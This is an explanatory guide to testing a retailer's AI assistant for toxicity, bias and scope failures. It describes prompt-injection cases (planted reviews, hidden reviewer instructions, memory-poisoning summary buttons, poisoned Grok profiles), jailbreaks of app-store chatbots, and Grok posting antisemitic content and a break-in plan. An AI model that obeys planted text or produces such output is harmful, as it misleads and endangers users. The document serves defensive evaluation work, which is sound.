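Jiang and colleagues used Perspective to sort the planted text, calling it openly toxic if it scored above 0.9 and less obvious if it scored below 0.5. The less obvious text did more damage. They think OpenAI's safeguards caught some of the openly toxic text. A shop that had used Perspective to remove everything above 0.5 from its database would therefore have kept the more effective text.

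The researchers also had GPT-3.5 grade the replies. Its toxicity results were within six percentage points of the human graders', but it missed much of the bias they found. For altered queries to GPT-4, it found bias in 67% of replies, while the human graders found it in 99%.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because both models are obsolete and newer ones resist most planted instructions far better. The 100% figure for the system prompt was never very informative, since a developer who wants a rude assistant can ask for one in that prompt. The database results matter more, because suppliers and customers write much of the text that a shop's assistant reads. Testing with only the 50 normal queries would not have revealed any problem.

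### Harmful text in harmless tasks

Toxic text can also come from the user, as part of an innocent request. A customer might paste in a neighbour's abusive letter and ask for a summary. In a March 2026 study, Chu and colleagues tested how models handle such requests. They used an uncensored model to write 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, from hate to self-harm. They then paired each text with nine tasks that OpenAI's policy permits, such as translating, summarising or explaining it. This produced 12,213 requests for each of the nine models tested.

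GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response to 35.5% of the requests and Gemini-3-Pro to 38.9%. Llama 3, a small model from Meta, had the lowest rate at 4.3%. Translation produced harmful output 51% of the time on average, the highest rate of any task, compared with 7% for writing a post on the same topic.

The overall rates cover much more than toxicity. Dividing the study's category scores by the nine tasks gives GPT-5.2 harmful-response rates of about 15% for hateful texts, 34% for harassment, 51% for threatening harassment and 81% for violent texts.

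Whether these responses count as failures is debatable. Chu and colleagues argue that a human translator should refuse such work, citing a professional code of ethics. But someone who receives a threatening letter in a foreign language needs an accurate translation, and so do the police. The grading can't distinguish these legitimate requests from harmful ones, because OpenAI's moderation service labelled the responses by content alone. The same service had also selected the harmful texts, so harms it fails to detect are missed in both the selection and the grading. The rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how much harm any of them would do.

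Harmful responses fell substantially when the researchers told models to check the supplied text for safety before starting the task, and developers can use this finding straight away.

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since, but a newer model isn't always safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 21.7%. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is another example, with its slightly weaker handling of single harmful requests. The garden retailer should repeat its tests whenever it changes models, even if the provider describes the new one as an improvement.

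### Grok and other public failures

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posts its replies publicly on X, so its failures are unusually visible. Futurism reported that racist users repeatedly manipulated it into posting slurs in March 2025. Its most notorious failure came in July 2025.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the software around Grok, and the update was live for 16 hours. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of these posts were unprompted. TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk* reports that a user also asked Grok that week for a plan to break into the home of the political commentator Will Stancil, and that Grok posted one that included a sexual assault.

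Musk blamed manipulation by users, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact. A few days later, xAI said instead that the update had brought back old instructions, and that its experiments had traced the problem to three of them. These told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. As a result, xAI said, Grok prioritized matching earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly.

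The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified", in a comment reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He pointed to a widely shared exchange in which Grok introduced the antisemitism itself and other users objected. This is strong evidence against Musk's explanation. It also counts against the instruction to mirror users' tone as a full explanation, but the instruction about causing offence could have had an effect without any hostile user. Both instructions came from xAI. A retailer that tells its assistant to match the customer's tone is using a milder form of the mirroring instruction, and should test it with angry customers.

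In August 2026, Grok publicly accused Musk, without any basis, of a serious sexual crime and called for his assassination. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), Grok was repeating text from user profiles. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), which summarises a report by Futurism, adds that users had put the text there to provoke the chatbot. Grok gave the "prompt-injection" explanation when users asked what had happened. A chatbot's account of its own failure is generated text and may be wrong, but this one fits what the users did. The toxic words were in the profiles, so a filter that checked only the users' messages could have missed them. The accusation also raises the question of who is liable for defamation.

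Ordinary companies have had milder versions of these problems. In January 2024, a customer got the parcel firm DPD's chatbot to swear and criticise the company. DPD blamed an update and switched off the AI part of the service. In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to the game Fortnite, and players soon got it to swear. Epic said it released a fix within 30 minutes. DPD and xAI both traced their problems to an update, which suggests that testing before launch isn't enough.

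### A test plan for the garden retailer

Goh and colleagues recommend testing the whole application from the outside, as a customer would use it. They cite studies in which adding document retrieval or slightly changing the system prompt made a model less safe. A provider's published results can't reflect changes the garden retailer makes later. The retailer should test on a private copy of its site so that no real customer sees the planted text.

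| Group | What the testers send | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Real customer questions, chosen at random from the logs with personal details removed | 300 |
| Provoking | Angry or abusive messages, and requests for insults or offensive jokes | 200 |
| Injected | Ordinary questions that lead the assistant to a review, page or profile with planted text | 200 |
| Other languages | A mixture of the first three groups, in each language that customers often use | 200 per language |
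| Multi-turn | Long conversations that start politely and become hostile | 100 |

In the injected group, the planted text should include both open abuse and milder wording, since milder wording worked better in 2023. Each question also needs a run with a clean page to show whether the planted text caused the reply. Fluent speakers should grade replies in other languages, because a classifier that misses an insult in Hindi will make the assistant look safe in that language. The multi-turn group covers failures like Grok's in July 2025, when earlier posts in a thread affected later replies.

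A classifier with a low cut-off can do the first round of grading. People then read everything it flags, plus a random sample of what it passes, to estimate how much it misses. Goh and colleagues call this evaluating the evaluator. They found that a language model worked best for recognising refusals by the two chatbots they tested.

The retailer should report each group separately. If 12 of the provoking conversations and none of the ordinary ones produce a toxic reply, the rates are 6% and 0%. The combined rate of 2.4% describes neither group, and would change if the testers ran more of one kind of conversation.

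Goh and colleagues don't set a pass mark, because acceptable risk varies between organisations. They suggest treating the first result as a baseline and reading the failures to decide whether they are tolerable. A poor score needn't prevent a launch if another measure, such as requiring users to log in, reduces the risk. A perfect score can also be misleading, because an assistant that refuses every question produces no toxic output.

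### What no toxic replies in 300 tests means

Even if none of the 300 ordinary conversations produces a toxic reply, the true rate could be above zero, because a rare failure may not appear in a small sample.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that a single conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 do is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

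(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If about 300 tests produce no toxic output, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At any higher rate, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit. At 100,000 conversations a month, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 toxic ones.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Toxic conversations a month, at most |
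|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first row matches the size of the toxicity test by Jiang and colleagues, so even their result of 0% for the untampered chatbot was weak evidence that it was safe. A single toxic reply in 300 tests would raise the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, that they are independent, and that the graders catch every toxic reply. If the graders catch only 80%, the bound rises to about 1,240 conversations a month. Variations on the same message also provide less evidence than separate messages. For example, Goh and colleagues made their 33,600 harder prompts by applying attack templates to 1,600 basic ones, an average of 21 versions each. Testing 300 clean conversations in English also doesn't establish a bound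 on the rate of toxic replies in Polish.

The bound applies to conversations chosen at random, so even a sample with no toxic output doesn't limit what a determined attacker can do by choosing messages deliberately. For example, one unusual kind of message might nearly always produce a slur, but only one customer in a million would send it by accident. The retailer could run 30,000 tests without finding it. An attacker who found it could use it every time and post it online for thousands of others to use.

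Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The provoking and injected groups are still worth running because they reveal weaknesses that the retailer can fix, but a clean result means only that those particular attempts failed. It is more informative to measure how much work an attack takes. The retailer could give two skilled testers two days each to get a toxic reply, record how long it takes to get the first toxic reply, and repeat this after each major change.

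## Testing for biased output

Because a biased reply usually looks like ordinary advice, a tester has to compare many replies to inputs that differ in only one respect.

"Bias" can mean two faults. Group bias is unfair treatment or stereotyping of people because of their sex, race, dialect or a similar characteristic. It mostly comes from training and is usually unintended. A planted slant is a preference for a product, person or view that someone deliberately introduced through prompt injection or the system prompt.

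The garden assistant shows group bias if it gives simpler advice about chainsaws to customers with women's names. The hidden preference for one supplier's fertiliser is a planted slant. To test for group bias, the retailer changes the customer and keeps the product pages the same, and to test for a planted slant it does the reverse. The retailer can delete planted text, but it can only reduce group bias by changing its prompt or its model.

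### What a single reply can't show

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and a name often indicates sex or ethnicity. Each user sees only the answers given under their own name, which makes differences between names hard to notice. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) warns that, with hundreds of millions of users, small differences linked to names could reinforce stereotypes overall even if no single user detects them.

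Bias planted in the input can be just as hard to notice. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), researchers hid an instruction to write a favourable review in each of 1,441 academic papers, then had a language model review them. The average rating rose by about 0.35 points, to 7.21, but the reviews discussed almost the same strengths and weaknesses as before, in almost the same vocabulary, so someone reading a single review would have seen nothing unusual beyond a slightly generous score.

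### How paired testing works

In a paired test, the tester gives a model two inputs that differ in only one detail and compares the outputs. Economists have long used the method to study employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

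In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen language models act as employers. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model evaluated all 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

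Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers provide information about bias. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, it accepted only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. The gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a gap. If names made no difference, the two counts, *b* and *c*, should be about equal. The test statistic is:

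χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence that the names affected GPT-3.5's decisions. But someone reading those decisions one at a time couldn't have told which ones would have changed with a different name.

### Results when only the name changes

None of the 13 later models in the study significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable race or gender gap. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, had the largest gender gap, favouring women by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect the reversal came from changes in how providers train models to behave, but they didn't test this. They regard a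 preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated, approved or ranked people in job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

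To test whether their method could detect bias, they also planted artificial disparities of known size in the medical rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less, so the rankings could still contain small biases.

Their results also show how easily a test can mislead:

- Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four. That is about twice the largest group effect on the same ranking, though the difference between the two could be chance.
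- When the same profile appeared under four names, the models always ranked all four equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. They also gave ties when the profiles differed only in something like a hobby, so the ties don't show that a model was hiding a preference.
- When the researchers mixed in profiles of varying quality, the models volunteered that they were being tested only 2% of the time.
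- One of the researchers' own checks seemed to reveal a large disparity of 0.32 points. It shrank to 0.01 once they corrected for having shown the models different applications for different groups.

A retailer should therefore vary the order, make test questions look like real ones, and confirm that every group gets the same questions.

A name alone may also be too weak a signal to reveal bias. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, varying the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some of the wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Five models, mostly older ones, estimated salaries that averaged between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male versions, though for some individual CVs the female versions received higher estimates.

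Some of that gap comes from the adjectives. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 CVs the same wording, so that only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of four models still estimated higher salaries for men when playing an ordinary recruiter, but only one of four did when playing a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The percentages are weak evidence about current models, since the set included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The design is still worth copying, because salary estimates can reveal differences too small to change a yes-or-no answer.

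### Dialect in a shopping assistant

A shop always sees how its customers write, though it rarely sees their CVs. The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger for dialect than for names, although much of it comes from older models.

Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, is the closest match to the garden assistant. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested the live product through Amazon's mobile app. The researchers used software to convert Amazon's published example questions into five other varieties of English, then added variations such as typing errors to produce 720 prompts. Rufus made significantly more errors with African American, Indian and Singaporean English than with standard American English.

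Much of the problem came from questions that left out the word "is", as is common in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a specific product included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%). Without "is", Rufus got it wrong in 25 of 36 cases (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. Amazon may have fixed this since, but a retailer can run the same check in an afternoon.

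Dialect can also affect how a model judges the writer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared how six models labeled the sentiment of social media posts in African American English and standard American English. Translation can change a post's meaning, so the researchers made a second version in African American English as a control and kept only posts whose label matched across the two African American English versions. The label still changed between dialects for 13% to 48% of those posts, depending on the model. A retailer that uses a model to identify angry customers could send some of them to the wrong queue.

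*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning but in different dialects. Three older models rated the tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. They rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the gap generally grew when both versions were shown together. If the garden assistant ranks complaints against each other, the retailer should test it on rankings as well as on single messages.

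For its own group-bias test, the retailer could rewrite each of 300 real questions in the different ways its customers write, and have native speakers check the wording. It could then compare the share of correct answers, the average price of the products recommended, and how often the assistant offers a refund across the versions.

### The first planted slants

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that an indirect injection could slant a chatbot's answers. They hid instructions in web pages on their own computers, opened the pages in Microsoft's Edge browser, and questioned Bing Chat in the sidebar.

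In one demonstration, the hidden text contained a description of a person with conservative or liberal views and an instruction to agree with that person. It mentioned no specific issues, but Bing Chat's answers matched the described politics across a range of topics. Another demonstration made Bing Chat avoid *The New York Times*. When asked about the newspaper, the chatbot answered that the paper had lost its credibility, citing as evidence an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge. A third demonstration produced unlabelled advertising.

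Greshake and colleagues gave examples but no success rates, and the model they tested is obsolete. Jiang and colleagues measured product bias later that year, treating a dishonest developer as the attacker. The most worrying part of the Bing demonstrations is that the chatbot sometimes ran further searches to support the planted view. The reader then got a slanted answer with citations, which made it look more trustworthy.

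### Planted recommendations from real companies

By 2026, ordinary businesses were trying to bias AI assistants in their own favour. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic, looking for those that open an assistant with a message already filled in. It found 50 different messages, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to make the assistant remember the company favourably. Many were behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page. A user who clicks gets the summary, but the assistant may also store a preference for the company that affects later conversations.

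In Microsoft's fictional example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog. Weeks later, the finance chief, who has forgotten the click and wouldn't know to look for a stored instruction, asks the same assistant to compare cloud suppliers. It strongly recommends the company behind the blog. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which also stays with the user and keeps promoting a brand. The companies it found using these buttons were all real businesses, including a security vendor. Free tools make the buttons easy to add.

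These figures count attempts, so they don't show how often anyone received a slanted recommendation. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Microsoft also sells security products that can search for such links. Still, the report is good evidence that companies have a motive to slant recommendations, because these companies tried it despite the risk of losing customers and damaging their reputations.

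If the garden retailer's assistant remembers customers between visits, a test that inserts text and asks for a recommendation in the same conversation would miss a delayed effect. The testers should also ask in a new conversation, using the same account.

### Hidden instructions to reviewers

Academic peer review provides some of the best measurements of deliberately planted bias, because each review usually includes a score. In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv with text meant only for AI reviewers, hidden by methods such as white lettering. Most of the hidden text was just a request for praise or acceptance, but in three manuscripts it specified which strengths to emphasise and which trivial faults to mention. A review that followed those instructions would look balanced because it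 would contain criticism.

Some people defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap could use a neutral instruction, whereas these instructions all benefited the author. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, made the same distinction in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). They treated hidden text that seeks a favourable review as misconduct, but accepted hidden text that detects AI use.

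The effect of a hidden instruction depends heavily on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) hid one instruction in each of 898 papers and had 12 models review them. Of the papers that Gemini-3-Flash had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, about two thirds scored 8 or higher with it. For GPT-5.4, the figure was about 2%.

GPT-5.4's result may overstate how well such models resist hidden text, because the instruction was blunt. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers hid text in every 2026 submission, instructing AI models to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. This caught 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. In tests beforehand, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.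 The models and methods differ from those of Li and colleagues, but the contrast fits Gong and colleagues' finding that models resist an obvious injection better than one that leaves the task looking normal.

Two other studies show how a summary figure can mislead. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports that simple hidden instructions achieved acceptance rates of up to 100%. But many models accepted more than 95% of papers without any hidden text, so most of that rate reflected the models' ordinary leniency. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test with 50 rejected papers in which one review system's average score changed less than the others'. But that system's individual scores varied widely, and the reviews showed that the hidden text had strongly influenced every system. Clean runs therefore matter as much here as in toxicity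 tests, and testers should check the spread of results as well as the average.

Input text can bias a model's output without containing a hidden instruction. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. A supplier could likewise polish a product description until the garden assistant favours the product. An injection detector would miss this because the description contains no instruction, but comparing recommendations before and after the rewrite would reveal the change.

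### Slant aimed at particular readers

An attacker can also bias the output for certain users only. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* (December 2024) highlighted a security researcher's finding that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. Text planted by an attacker could therefore tailor the output to the user. In the examples, a person with a particular name would get a false statement, the holder of a particular account would be told Grok was unavailable, and users in the United States would see one city's name replaced with another's. The researcher reported the problems to xAI, which closed all the reports as "Informational".

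Someone can plant a slant that only one group receives, which combines both kinds of bias. A supplier could have the garden assistant recommend its most expensive fertiliser only to customers in wealthy postcodes. The retailer's testers might never see this from their own accounts, and if it affected one customer in twenty, the average across all customers would show only a twentieth of the shift. The simplest defence is to leave personal details out of the prompt unless the assistant needs them. If it needs them, the testers should repeat the test with several invented customers and report each one's results separately.

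### A worked example with 200 comparisons

To measure a planted preference, the retailer's testers write 200 questions that ask the assistant to choose between two similar fertilisers, brand A and brand B. Each brand comes first in 100 of the questions. The testers run every question once with clean product pages and once with a planted review that favours brand A, each time in a fresh session. The assistant chooses brand A in 100 of the clean runs (50%) and in 128 of the runs with the planted review (64%).

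The difference is 14 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between samples of this size, is:

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 200 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The 95% interval is 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or roughly 4 to 24 points. It excludes zero, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. If 2,000 conversations a month end in a choice between these brands, the review would move about 280 of them to brand A, plausibly between 90 and 470. If each affected customer overspends by £3, the total is about £840 a month.

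This formula treats the two sets of runs as separate samples. Both sets use the same questions, so the retailer can get a more precise estimate by counting the questions on which the assistant changed its choice. Suppose 34 choices changed from brand B to brand A and 6 changed the other way. The difference is still 28 out of 200, or 14 points, but the 95% interval narrows to about 8 to 20 points.

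Some choices may change by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Testers can measure this variation by running the clean pages twice. They should also plant one blatant preference as a control, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, because a test that misses it would probably miss anything subtler.

Detecting smaller slants requires much larger tests. To estimate a difference to within 3 points with the first formula, the retailer would need about 2,100 questions for each condition. If the planted review affected only one customer in twenty, the average shift would be 0.7 points, and a test of 200 questions would almost certainly miss it.

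### What counts as neutral

The 50% in the clean runs is a baseline and may not be the fair result. If brand A is cheaper and works better, a good assistant should recommend it far more than half the time. The test shows that the review changed the assistant's choices, whether or not the original choices were right. Planted bias is therefore easier to test for than bias in general, because the tester doesn't have to decide what a neutral answer would be.

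The retailer can check the assistant's answers about fertiliser against prices and ingredients, but there is no agreed standard for political answers. If a customer asks whether the government should ban peat compost, the assistant could give both sides equal space, follow the weight of the evidence, or decline to answer. Some readers will call equal space false balance, and others will see weighing the evidence as taking sides.

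Paired tests can detect some kinds of bias. Testers can ask for the best case for a ban and the best case against it, then compare the length, tone and number of caveats. If the assistant argues one side fluently and keeps apologising for the other, most people would call that a slant. But the test measures consistency, and identical treatment isn't always fair. If one side's case depends on a false claim, the assistant should say so, even though this will make its two answers look uneven.

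The customer's politics can also affect the answer. Greshake and colleagues cite research in which models trained on human feedback tended to repeat users' political views back to them. Such an assistant could seem fair to everyone, because each user would only see it agree with them. To detect this, the testers keep the question the same and vary the political views the customer states.

If a developer thinks a model leans one way and adds an instruction to correct it, critics may call the instruction itself biased. xAI's instruction to Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people is an example. No test can settle that disagreement, but a developer can publish the standard it uses and test against it. The garden retailer can more easily have its assistant decline political questions and check that it declines them evenly.

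### Disclosed and hidden commercial preferences

A shop is entitled to promote its own products, and customers can allow for that if they know about it. If the garden assistant tells customers that it lists the retailer's own brand first, a 64% preference for that brand is an open sales policy. Otherwise, customers are likely to mistake it for impartial advice.

The comparison test gives 64% in both cases, so the retailer has to check disclosure separately, by counting how many of the own-brand recommendations carry the label. The label belongs in the reply because few customers will read a terms page first. Greshake and colleagues raised a similar concern about Microsoft's plans for advertising in Bing Chat. They argued that, unlike with advertisements in search results, users might not be able to tell which parts of an answer were advertising.

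If a retailer's assistant falsely calls the house compost the best on the market, adding "our own brand" still leaves the customer misinformed. The retailer also can't disclose a preference that a supplier has planted without its knowledge. When testing for a planted preference, the retailer should leave its own disclosed preference switched on in the runs both with and without the supplier's text, so that the difference between them measures only the effect of that text.

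## Testing whether an application stays within its scope

The retailer makes many decisions about the garden assistant's scope, such as having it decline political questions, and most of them rule out something the model could do well. A scope test has to check that the assistant refuses requests outside its scope and still answers those inside it.

### A small region inside a large one

The retailer has to keep the garden assistant within a scope much smaller than what the provider allows, which is itself smaller than what the model can do. Ordinary software needs no such restriction. The search box on the retailer's website can't write an essay, because nobody programmed it to. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Jailbreak*, describe this as a change in the developer's job, from building abilities to restricting them. They use the term "capability space" for the part of a model's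 abilities that a developer selects for an application. If *C* stands for the developer's constraints and *T* for the set of intended tasks, the definition sets two conditions on the probability that the model completes a task *t* when it receives an input *a*:

- P(*a*, *t* | *C*) > 0 for tasks in *T*
- P(*a*, *t* | *C*) → 0 for tasks outside *T*, whatever the input

The condition for intended tasks is very weak, since an assistant that answered one delivery question in a thousand would meet it. The condition for other tasks is almost impossible to meet, because "whatever the input" covers every possible wording. A practical test therefore measures how often the assistant performs intended tasks and how often it performs other tasks.

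The definition also assumes that the developer knows what belongs in *T*. Zhang and colleagues examined 11,176 public system prompts on AgentBuilder, Baidu's platform for building LLM applications, and found that 43% contained no restrictions. The garden retailer can easily classify a question about returns or a request for a school essay. A request for a courgette recipe is harder to classify, because a customer who has just bought the seeds might reasonably expect one. If the retailer doesn't settle such cases in writing before the test, graders will settle them differently.

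### Downgrade, upgrade and jailbreak

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which an application's boundary can fail.

In a capability downgrade, an input makes the application do its own job badly. Their example is a cryptocurrency firm that uses a model to check its operators' transactions. A dishonest operator words an input so that the model approves a theft. A planted review that makes the garden assistant misstate the returns deadline is also a capability downgrade.

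In a capability upgrade, the application does work that its developer never intended, such as writing Python for a customer, but stays within the provider's limits. In a capability jailbreak, it bypasses both the developer's and the provider's limits and will carry out arbitrary tasks, including malicious ones.

A downgraded assistant still talks about returns, so off-topic questions can't reveal the downgrade. The retailer has to compare the assistant's answers to clean and tampered inputs, as in the test for planted bias. Zhang and colleagues did this with 2,790 pairs of inputs in 28 scenarios, such as screening CVs. The misleading text caused errors in 24% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 36% for Mistral 7B, with four other models in between. All six were small, older models that anyone can download, and the researchers didn't run this test on finished applications.

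### What 199 popular applications would do

Zhang and colleagues tested real products for upgrades and jailbreaks. They collected details of 807,207 applications from four platforms and chose the 50 most popular on each. One had become unavailable, which left 199. They sorted the applications into 20 categories, such as law, shopping and weather, and sent each one tasks from the other categories. An application that completed tasks from at least 15 categories counted as upgraded. They also sent malicious requests, some plainly worded and some reworded with published jailbreak techniques, and repeated the test up to three times when an application refused.

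| Platform | Tested | Tasks from 15 or more categories | Malicious task, plainly worded | Malicious task, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store (OpenAI) | 50 | 49 | 0 | 46 |
| Coze (ByteDance) | 50 | 35 | 13 | 47 |
| AgentBuilder (Baidu) | 49 | 33 | 0 | 47 |
| Poe | 50 | 27 | 4 | 38 |
| Total | 199 | 144 (72%) | 17 (9%) | 178 (89%) |

The paper's abstract describes the 178 as applications that could perform tasks from more than 15 scenarios or malicious tasks. The table shows that 178 is only the number that completed a reworded malicious task. On the GPT Store, 49 applications did tasks from many categories but only 46 did a malicious one, so at least three upgraded applications aren't among the 178. The number with either fault must be at least 181, or 91%. (The paper's text also swaps the upgrade figures for AgentBuilder and Poe, which doesn't affect this total.)

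The figure of 144 is a weaker finding than it looks, because the paper inferred each application's category from its public description, and the developer may have intended a broader scope. A study helper that answers questions about law, books and finance could be working as intended. The figure is better evidence of how much these applications will do than of how often they exceed their intended scope. The applications also came from public marketplaces in 2024, and a company's own support assistant may have tighter limits.

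In a smaller experiment that is more useful to developers, Zhang and colleagues built two applications on each platform, one with an unrestricted prompt and one with the same prompt plus explicit limits. The limits cut the number of out-of-scope tasks the application carried out by between 5.3% and 80%, depending on the platform and model. In one case on AgentBuilder, the number fell from 15 of 21 task types to three. The same limits were much less effective with Claude 3 Haiku on Poe, so a retailer can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

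A developer's prompt can also make an application less safe. Seventeen applications carried out malicious tasks without any rewording of the request, and the researchers suspected that the developers had told these applications never to refuse a user. When the researchers put such an instruction in their own applications, it sometimes overrode the model's safety training.

The applications that best resisted attempts to take them out of scope had limits set outside the conversation. One ran an IQ test with a fixed series of ten questions, and another produced an image whatever the user typed. Some checked the topic of each message first, but this was less reliable because the check relied on the model. The garden retailer could handle returns through a form with buttons and keep the open chat for plant questions.

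### Twenty-one assistants and three kinds of question

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants whose scope the researchers wrote themselves, so they didn't have to work it out from the outside, as Zhang and colleagues did for most applications. They created 21 assistants for jobs such as booking medical appointments or answering staff questions for a human resources department. Each system prompt set out the assistant's role, what it could and couldn't do, and a standard reply for anything else. The researchers ran the assistants on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

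In English, each assistant received:

- 50 proper questions, which GPT-5 wrote and three people checked
- 3,351 plain off-topic questions, taken from a well-known collection of multiple-choice exam questions
- 3,351 disguised off-topic questions, which were the same exam questions reworded by a model to look like part of the assistant's job

One disguised question is a fractions exercise reworded as a query about figures in a compliance audit, with the same answer. Including the Chinese and Hindi versions, each model received more than 220,000 questions.

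The main comparison covers twelve of the models, two from each of six families. In English, they refused an average of about 70% of the plain off-topic questions but only 26% of the disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives a failure rate of 12.24% on plain questions, which is close to the average for the larger model in each family.)

Of the seven Qwen models tested with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, five did worse overall with reasoning and two did better. Reasoning raised the share of disguised questions refused by Qwen-3 30B, one of the two that improved, from 24% to 93%, but lowered it from 17% to 4% for the similarly sized Qwen-3 32B. A retailer that switches reasoning on or off should repeat the test, as it would after changing models.

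### What a single score hides

Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score for "operational safety". They average the refusal rates for plain and disguised questions, then take the harmonic mean of that average and the acceptance rate for proper questions. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a model can't score well by refusing everything or answering everything.

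Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of proper questions and refused 69.73% of plain off-topic questions and 4.21% of disguised ones:

average refusal rate = (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97

score = 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) ≈ 53.93

A score of about 54 doesn't show how much the assistant's performance varies by type of request. It is excellent with genuine customers and fair at turning away obvious off-topic requests, but it answers about 96 in 100 disguised ones.

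Two models can also get the same score for opposite reasons. Qwen-3 235B scored 77.77 and GPT-4o mini scored 77.07. Suppose that 97,000 of the garden assistant's 100,000 monthly conversations are proper, 2,900 are plainly off-topic, and 100 are disguised. If the benchmark's rates held, the two models would make these mistakes:

| Mistakes in a month | Qwen-3 235B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Proper questions refused | 920 | 34,200 |
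| Plain off-topic questions answered | 20 | 69 |
| Disguised off-topic questions answered | 71 | 7 |

With GPT-4o mini, the retailer would turn away a third of its customers to avoid about fifteen unwanted answers. The score weights disguised and plain questions equally, although a retailer may rarely receive disguised ones. The retailer should report the three rates separately and weight them by its own traffic.

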